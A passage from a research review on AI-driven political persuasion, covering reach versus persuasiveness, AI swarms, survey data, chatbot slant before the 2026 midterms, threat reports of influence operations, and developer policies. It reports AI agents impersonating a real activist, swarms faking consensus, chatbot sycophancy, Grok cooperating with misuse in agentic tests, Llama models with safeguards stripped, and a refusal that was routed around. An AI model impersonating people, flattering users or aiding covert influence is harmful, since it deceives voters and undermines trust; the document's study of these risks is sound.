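The influence model multiplies its factors, so doubling the audience increases total influence as much as doubling the effect per person. The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* builds a general argument on this. Exposure means how many people see a message and pay attention to it. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message will therefore usually have more total influence than a highly persuasive one if far more people see it.

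The experiments fit the view that reach can matter more than persuasiveness. In the comparison with experts, even the AI systems had less than three times the effect of random lay people. Suppose two people post about a botched execution. One post is three times as persuasive as the other but reaches only 500 readers, while the other reaches 50,000 because a famous singer shares it. The less persuasive post has about 33 times the total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reach matters and cite it as a reason why AI that persuades better than experts may change less than expected.

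The argument is strongest against predictions of mass persuasion based only on laboratory effects. It is weaker as advice to a campaign, because most of the variation in exposure comes from things the campaign can't control, such as whether a singer shares a post. A campaign that has already bought all the reach it can afford still triples its influence by tripling the effect per person.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, apply similar reasoning to politics as a whole. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much of it AI produces, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. They see larger effects where AI makes it easier for groups with little money or staff to monitor people and produce content, and where governments that control AI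 development may build their preferred version of events into the technology.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay discuss the alarm about elections and cite a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an earlier commentary written with Mercier, they examined the fear that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, and concluded that such concerns were overblown.

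Much of the evidence since then supports the sceptics. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on politics will not read more because more articles exist, so quantity alone achieves little. GPT-3's propaganda was about as persuasive as the articles it imitated, which were written without AI, and tailoring has added very little. The sceptics' case on quality has weakened, though, because the best models are now clearly more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. The sceptics can reply that this improves only one of the three factors in the influence model, and that the share of people who engage is still tiny.

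### Imitating public agreement

A network of fake accounts might succeed by making a view look more popular than it is. This differs from the kind of influence assumed so far, which works by changing one mind at a time.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Schroeder had put it forward earlier with other researchers in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. The 2026 paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents (programs that can plan and act through online accounts) that work together on an influence operation. The agents keep stable identities, divide up the work and adjust to the response they get. Older bots repeated slogans and were easy to recognise, but the accounts in a swarm could each have their own history and writing style, and could disagree on small matters as members of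 a real community do.

Suppose a state legislator is undecided about a bill to abolish the death penalty. Over a month, several hundred apparently local accounts argue for keeping it, some angrily, some with regret, and one claiming to be a retired prison guard. The accounts don't change any voter's mind, but the legislator concludes that the district opposes abolition and votes no. The operation has succeeded even though its average influence in the influence model is zero.

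The people who draw conclusions from online opinion are often the ones with the most influence. Schroeder and colleagues make this point about Africa, where an estimated 36% of the population used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio is still the most common source of news across the 38 African countries in a recent survey. Limited internet access protects most people from direct contact with a swarm, but the connected minority includes many journalists, officials and religious leaders. They may mistake fabricated agreement for national opinion and repeat it on the radio, where listeners can't see which accounts it came from.

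The swarm argument is plausible, but much of it is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect people working with AI tools to come first. The effect of apparent agreement on ordinary readers is also uncertain. In the *Levers* experiments, chatbots whose strategy was to show that other people agreed were no more persuasive than chatbots with no particular strategy. Hearing from a chatbot that others agree is different from seeing hundreds of neighbours agree, so this result is only weak evidence against the swarm argument.

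Swarms also need exposure, and new accounts have few followers. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to demand more proof of identity as AI becomes more powerful, which would make it harder to open hundreds of accounts. But a swarm aimed at one legislator and a few local reporters needs a much smaller audience than an advertising campaign does.

### What simulated campaigns can show

Running a real swarm to study its effects would be unethical, so some researchers simulate one. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network with up to 100,000 users. Some represent ordinary people, each with a personality, a place in the network and numerical scores for attitudes such as trust in a source or support for a policy. Others work for an influence campaign. The program records which posts each ordinary user encounters, a language model assesses each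 encounter, and a fixed rule determines whether and by how much the user's score changes.

The researchers run the simulation with and without the campaign and compare the two:

lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with the campaign − movement without it

Like an experiment with a control group, the comparison shows what the campaign caused inside the simulation. But the researchers wrote the rule for how an encounter changes attitudes, and if that rule makes simulated people easy to persuade, the campaign will have a large effect. The simulation therefore cannot show how persuadable real people are, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure does not estimate real-world persuasion.

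Researchers can still use a simulation to answer what-if questions. They could keep the campaign and the rule fixed, change how the network chooses which posts to display, and see whether the campaign reaches fewer people. They could also generate complete records of artificial campaigns, which might help them design detection methods, since researchers outside the platforms rarely see all of a real campaign. A method that works on simulated users would still need a separate test on real ones.

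### How many people ask chatbots about elections

A campaign that builds its own chatbot has to attract users, which ChatGPT and its competitors already have. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half used chatbots, some 44% used ChatGPT, and 13% used chatbots to get news. In the same survey, 24% used chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*). Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so many people read machine-written answers without opening a chatbot.

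Far fewer use chatbots for elections. Pew asked 5,273 adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about them, as Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older people, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. It also breaks down what these users wanted:

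| Purpose | Share of those using chatbots for election information |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | 76% |
| Checking claims they had heard or read | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 40% |
| Registration, polling places or postal voting | 40% |

These percentages come from 427 people and have a margin of error of 5.7 points. Together with the 8%, they imply that about 3% of American adults asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate.

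Other surveys give higher figures for broader questions. In April 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that 56% of adults never used chatbots for political information, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes did. In May, a Change Research survey, published by caucusai in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project (2026), cites estimates of AI use for election information that range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked. The lowest figure probably best reflects how many people deliberately research a particular election, and the higher ones how many occasionally ask political questions.

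Even 8% is about nine times the engagement rate of the paid Meta advertisement, and these people started the conversation themselves. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the exposure that a campaign must buy. It also gives very many users the same model, so any slant would push them all in the same direction, whereas rival campaigns partly cancel each other out. How this exposure affects opinion depends on how a chatbot answers when nobody has told it to persuade.

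### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Early evidence came from a 2023 study of a writing assistant. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of the participants an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. A slanted suggestion may be harder to resist than a slanted article, because the person who accepts it has in effect written the argument.

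In 2024, Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters exchange five rounds of messages about Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had told the models to favour either candidate, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models are long out of date, and the result has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison.

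Neither experiment could show whether the change was for the worse. Somebody who changes their mind about a carbon tax after learning how it works may be better informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore uses a standard that people of different politics might accept, the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. People who disagree about what the group should conclude may still regard the process as fair. If chatbots shift opinion on the same proposals in the same directions as these polls do, that is some evidence that their influence is legitimate.

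The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules and energy. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

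About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers on the American political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure is not comparable with the 9.4 points of the *Levers* experiments, even after adjusting for the different scales, because it averages the size of each change regardless of direction. If one person's answer rises by a point and another's falls by a point, the result is 1, although the average opinion has not moved. The figure also includes the ordinary variation in people's answers.

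The main finding was that proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic must have produced it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much better than others.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. Individual opinions spread slightly further apart after these conversations, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, because chatbots tell people what they want to hear and a stranger from the other party does not, but they did not test this explanation.

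The result is reassuring about these six models, but it has limits. Half of the twelve topics were about chatbots themselves, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the last poll. A basic weakness of the comparison is that expert briefings and a language model's training text may share assumptions, in which case both would push opinion the same way even if those assumptions were wrong.

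### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

A chatbot's apparent slant depends heavily on how one asks. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test covering nearly 500 midterm races, in which the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The local electorate made only a limited difference. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

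OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because few voters tell a chatbot not to hedge, and ChatGPT adds its own instructions and a memory of earlier conversations.

The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided both problems by using people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions to ChatGPT from each account. Some were requests for voting advice, such as whom someone who cares most about the cost of living should support in the Texas race. Others were about candidates' positions, the current administration and local election news.

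Each question went in four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory switched on and twice with it off. The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT words its answer differently each time even when nothing else has changed. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers calculated

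effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers in the same setting differed by 0.5 anyway, the effect of memory would be 0.1. (These two figures are invented, but the actual result was also about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.)

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, for both Democrats and Republicans. Memory had the largest effect on answers to questions about news. Sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to come from differences in emphasis. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and both had used memory.

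When memory shifts an answer towards the user's party, the answer can become more or less partisan. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so personalisation removed a tilt towards the Democrats. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended voting for the Democrat.

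These results are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that the figures may change. The project measured the answers, not their effect on the people who asked. A slant of a tenth of a point probably has a very small effect. In a population with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, slants of this kind would roughly cancel out, so the influence model would give an average effect near zero. They could still leave the two parties slightly further apart, because each side's supporters would receive answers a little closer to what they already believed.

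## What covert operations and election campaigns have done with generated text

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift public opinion, usually by people who hide their identities. Much of what outsiders know about how these people use language models comes from the companies that run the models. A company can read what a suspicious user typed and search social media for the same text to see where it appeared and how many people saw it.

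Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category 1, the content stayed on one platform. In Category 2, it appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Category 3 requires some sign of a wider audience, and Category 4 means that the content reached mainstream media.

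| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Main use of Claude | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator for a Russian group linked to Wagner, in the Central African Republic | radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | daily broadcasts on a local FM station | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | articles for about 70 fake news sites | little visible engagement | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts | no sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
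| People producing content for Russian state media | articles, captions and scripts | about 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some text went on air | none given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | campaign plans, manuals, posts | channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh, supporting the Awami League party | at least 300 invented news stories | matching videos on several channels | 3 |
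| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | posts, and conversations in a real activist's name | mainly the group's own outlets | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | batches of 50 pro-government tweets | the network's own accounts | 1 |
| A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | reports, files on politicians, testimony for the United Nations | about 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |

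Anthropic's monitoring uncovered seven of the nine cases. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner provided the lead on the Central African case, and OpenAI provided the lead on the Kenya case.

The categories describe where a text went, not how many people read or believed it. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. The widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the text by radio and television, to audiences these outlets had long before anyone there used Claude.

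### Persuasion for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had an invented personality and political views. The operator, whom Anthropic did not name, used Claude to write replies and to choose whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

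These accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Liking a stranger's post counts as engagement, so the figure is closer to a count of attempts to influence people than of people influenced.

LKM Company worked on a larger scale, with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a slant for each national audience, and sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The Arg-CTRL paper had raised the concern that bots might spread arguments for only one side. LKM argued whichever side a customer wanted, which requires only a model that will argue either side.

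The 70 sites looked independent but shared their hosting, which allowed Anthropic to trace them all to one account. Many of the articles supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for them.

Nearly all the text in these cases was fixed messages, although conversations changed opinions more in the largest experiments. The clearest exception is the Iranian opposition group. Its members had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Operators may prefer posts because a conversation needs someone willing to reply.

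In these operations, people chose the topics and which side to support, and mostly used the model to save labour. None was an autonomous swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe.

### One request, six audiences

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to an experiment on reach. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

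| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |

One account had about 725 times as many followers as the other, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the text being machine-written. The tweets were not identical, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. But texts that one model wrote together are unlikely to differ 2,600-fold in appeal, and the case fits the argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness.

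Operations that had to build an audience from nothing did worse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts from China. One posed as Americans angry about the effect of data centres on electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no visible response.

OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres and because the second group had links to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts. Even if every detail is right, the case is no evidence that opposition to data centres comes from abroad. OpenAI itself describes the operators as exploiting concerns Americans already had.

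OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort, built around a supposed think tank in Israel with its own index of national sovereignty. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts advertising it. The posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT did not write the think tank's articles. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere.

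Another Russian-origin user had ChatGPT write commentaries on African politics, and several real African news websites published articles under the name of a scholar called Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he exists. It rated the operation at the low end of Category 4 because of these articles, although one of the operation's Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

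### A propaganda site before and after

DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation, switched to a language model on a known date. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the switch to study what the model changed.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From then on, it used a language model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the wording stopped matching the sources, and because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One article included a note that it had been written to favour Republicans and Trump and to show Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Another note identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.

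Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. (Output had fallen in the two months just before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the rise.)

The site also covered a wider range of topics. It had previously relied on a few partisan sources that already had its slant. With a model, it could take an ordinary news report, or a Russian one that needed translating, and add that slant.

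To test whether quality had fallen, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten written before the switch and ten written after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

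The rise in output is well documented, but its cause is less certain. The study had no comparison site, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. With only ten articles for each period, a few unusually strong or weak ones could hide a moderate difference in persuasiveness. The survey tested the articles on paid participants and did not measure how many Americans read DC Weekly.

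The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues think that the rewritten news mainly supported invented stories like this one by making the site look like a real newspaper, which it could do even if nobody found the text persuasive.

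### Operations that developers cannot see

OpenAI could in principle have noticed DC Weekly's requests, but a developer has no record of what operators ask a model that runs on their own computers. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, with the safeguards removed, that a Russian-linked network called CopyCop probably uses to write its articles. By September 2025, CopyCop had launched more than 200 new websites that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025). Investigators have to study such a network through its websites and published text.

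Sometimes one careless user reveals a covert operation. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

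OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the user's report and found it on several platforms. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most-viewed cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The search probably missed some of the campaign's posts because, according to the report, platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

Other reports by this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running locally. OpenAI could match some of the described harassment to real posts, but much of the rest left no public trace.

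Researchers at Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of documents belonging to GoLaxy, a Beijing company, and the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab later analysed them, as reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy publicly offers to gather data and analyse public sentiment. In the documents, it claims it can reshape opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System", according to the New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

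DiMolfetta writes in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The Vanderbilt researchers also concluded that it had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) adds that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

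A private firm doing such work would not be unusual in China. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes companies as a built-in part of the country's censorship and propaganda, and OpenAI traced the data-centre campaign to a probable contractor for provincial governments.

The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy had prepared and wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a company has reason to exaggerate its powers, as Cambridge Analytica probably did. The profiles alone don't show that any American received propaganda based on them. If some did, the experiments on tailoring suggest that the profiles made it only slightly more persuasive, though a profile can also help an operator choose whom to contact or pressure.

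### Why the operations that get caught may mislead

Most of the operations in these reports had small audiences, but this does not show that most operations do. The table shows what investigators would find if 100 operations were running, 10 of them large, under two invented sets of detection rates.

| Chance of detection | Small ones found | Large ones found | Large ones as a share of those found |
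|---|---|---|---|
| 50% if small, 10% if large | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| 10% if small, 50% if large | 9 | 5 | 36% |

The true share is 10% in both rows. The second row is plausible because a large operation leaves more traces. But a well-funded one can run its own models and hide better, which supports the first row. Nobody knows which is closer to reality.

Published cases are unrepresentative even of the operations that have been detected. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. It also stopped some operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains why they were small.

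Reach is hard to measure even for a known operation. Anthropic cannot track a text after someone publishes it, and views and likes may come from other fake accounts. The software that BBS built for Malaysia had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should get, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Its dashboard showed millions of views and likes for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. Visible engagement can also understate reach, because many people read a post without reacting to it.

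Threat reports have no control group, so even a large audience would not show whether an operation changed opinions. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, without today's language models. It reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone, but researchers still debate its impact, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

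They are much better evidence that a practice exists, especially when someone outside the company can check it. All Eyes on Wagner had independently identified the people behind the Central African radio operation, and anyone can look up the articles by Manuel Godsin. A single well-documented case can show that an advertising agency will sell slanted news in 20 languages, but not how many agencies do.

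### Chatbots that text voters

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some American campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters in the campaigns' own names. They gave the chatbots approved material about the candidate. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), one system can hold thousands of conversations in a day, far more than staff and volunteers could manage.

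Campaigns and their suppliers mostly describe these chatbots as a way to listen to voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that the chatbot was another way to make people "feel seen and listened to", although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion supplies such chatbots, told NPR that they can answer voters' questions on subjects such as police reform and tax (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026).

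The chatbots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. In some cases the chatbots try to change the voter's mind. Some people in the political texting business told NPR that this use of AI would be revolutionary, while others called political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

In the experiments, deep canvassing and motivational interviewing, which both rely on getting people to talk, were among the least persuasive approaches. Listening and persuading may therefore require different instructions, and a chatbot that mainly asks questions may change few minds. It could still be worth the money if it finds supporters who need a reminder to vote or helps the campaign choose which issue to talk about.

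CBS News reported shortly before the vote that early research suggested the approach can work. A campaign would need a control group to learn whether its own texts worked. The election result does not provide one, because candidates who used chatbots differed from the others in party, money and opponents, and a candidate can gain votes from the texts and still lose.

A single campaign would find the test difficult. Suppose that 5% of the voters it texts have a conversation, and that the conversation raises support for the candidate among them by 5 percentage points. Averaged over everyone who got a text, the effect is 0.25 points. A yes-or-no answer has a spread of about 50 points when opinion is evenly divided, so by the earlier rule for sample size the campaign would need

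16 × (50 ÷ 0.25)² = 640,000 people in each group

The two groups together would be larger than the population of any congressional district.

A cheaper design sends everyone the same opening text and randomly assigns those who reply to a conversation about the candidate or about something neutral. The campaign then compares only people who replied, so the expected difference is the full 5 points. This design needs 16 × (50 ÷ 5)² = 1,600 people in each group, which takes about 64,000 opening texts. The campaign would also have to ask all 3,200 people how they voted, and many people who answer one text from a campaign won't answer another.

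## Safeguards in models, accounts and detection tools

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the text, and readers whom the text affects. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) groups possible safeguards by which of these needs they target. The list drew on a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

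| What the propagandist needs | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|
| A capable model | models that keep closer to the facts; limits on data and hardware |
| Access to the model | usage rules; norms about releasing models |
| A way to spread the text | identifying machine text; proof that an account belongs to a person |
| Receptive readers | media literacy campaigns; tools that help readers judge a text |

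Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse every item. They expected some to be socially unworkable, some to need technical breakthroughs, and some to introduce unacceptable risks.

Making models more factual is the least intrusive of these safeguards, but it mainly protects readers from false figures. In the *Levers* experiments, imitation training raised the share of accurate claims and left persuasion essentially unchanged, so a propagandist could still use a more accurate model to persuade people.

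### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, impersonation and attempts to discourage people from voting. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

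| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Helping someone draft a speech that a person will deliver | Producing campaign emails, texts or posts at scale |
| Suggesting slogans for a person to use | Adapting messages to particular voters, even if a person checks each one |
| Analysing polls and other data for planning | Deciding which voter should get which message |
| Writing internal memos and briefings | Running a public chatbot that talks with voters |

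A candidate for governor may therefore use ChatGPT to draft a speech against the death penalty, but not to text the same argument to 50,000 voters. The rules cover all users, including people with no link to an official campaign. The chatbots that texted voters before the midterms would break these rules if they ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it set the rules to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

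Under this definition, a thousand posts for abolishing the death penalty would not count as campaigning in a state where no ballot measure proposes abolition, although the bans on lobbying and fake comments might apply. OpenAI is stricter with its advertisers, whose ads cannot include political persuasion about public policy or elections under its *Ad policies*.

Other developers set different limits. Anthropic used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but does not ban campaigning in general. Meta's terms for Llama 3 prohibit disinformation, unauthorised impersonation and presenting the model's output as human writing. A party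 that openly sent machine-written leaflets in its own name would break OpenAI's rules but probably not Google's or Meta's. Writing the leaflets in the name of an invented prison guard would probably break all four companies' rules.

### Why refusal is difficult

A student preparing for a debate and an employee of a propaganda firm can both ask a model for 300 words in favour of the death penalty. Their requests may use identical wording, and the same essay would satisfy both. The harm occurs later, when somebody publishes the essay under a false name, which the model cannot detect.

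If 10,000 people ask a language model for a persuasive political essay and 20 of them are propagandists, refusing every request will turn away 9,980 people with ordinary reasons for asking. The 20 propagandists can still write the essay themselves or use another developer's model.

Refusal works better when the argument itself is harmful, as with recruitment for a terrorist group. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on such topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every persuasion request in their test, without any trick to get round its safeguards. Kowal and colleagues found that models tested in August 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, had attempted persuasion less often on clearly harmful topics than on controversial ones,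 but even the most cautious still sometimes tried.

The contrast between companies suggests that developers can train models to refuse extreme requests when they choose to. But it can't be used to predict how models treat ordinary politics. Models usually accept one-sided requests on ordinary political topics, and frequent refusals there would mostly affect people like the student.

xAI trains its models to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, while trying not to refuse merely controversial ones, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Arguing for or against executions is legal, so under this approach a model should agree to do it.

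The same document also shows why refusals may be unreliable. In xAI's automated tests of Grok 4.20 as an agent, the model cooperated with misuse in 18% of scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged misuse. The older Grok 4 cooperated in 16% either way. xAI attributes the change to better instruction-following. The scenarios covered misuse in general, but the problem applies to persuasion too, because the ability that lets a model keep reliably to an assigned stance may also make it easier for an operator to override its refusals.

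### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, in which they commit to testing for dangerous abilities and adding protections when a model reaches a set threshold. Persuasion has an uncertain place in these frameworks.

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated persuasion on four levels, from low to critical. It could not sell a model that it still rated high after adding safeguards. It rated o1, a 2024 model, as medium. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules, its instructions for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. The campaigning ban in the November 2026 policy is one of those usage rules.

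The decision means that the safeguard acts later. A framework rating can delay a release, whereas a usage rule takes effect only once people have the model. There is a case for the change, because frameworks of this kind mainly concern sudden and irreversible disasters, such as chemical attacks, and a shift in opinion that falls to 14% of its original size within five to ten months does not closely resemble one. But opinions that last only a week can decide an election, and the result stands after they fade.

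Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

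Google DeepMind's framework sets a demanding standard. The AI systems that beat championship debaters moved opinion by about 13 points, but that result alone would not meet the standard, because it involved ordinary policy issues and no severe harm was in view. Google DeepMind distinguishes harm to a person's ability to reason from harm that results from the changed belief, and its framework covers only the second. The model that shames a murdered woman's brother into supporting executions would fall under the framework only if such conversations led to large-scale damage.

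The company thinks a model that reaches the threshold should have moderately strong protection against theft. It argues that very costly security would not be justified, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and society can defend itself. Possible safeguards it lists for the publicly available service include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification.

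Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models did. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, an early-warning level meant to trigger a closer look. The comparison with earlier models is only mildly reassuring, since those models may already have been persuasive. The result also concerns the model's ability to manipulate people, not its willingness to do so, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost everything Kowal and colleagues asked for.

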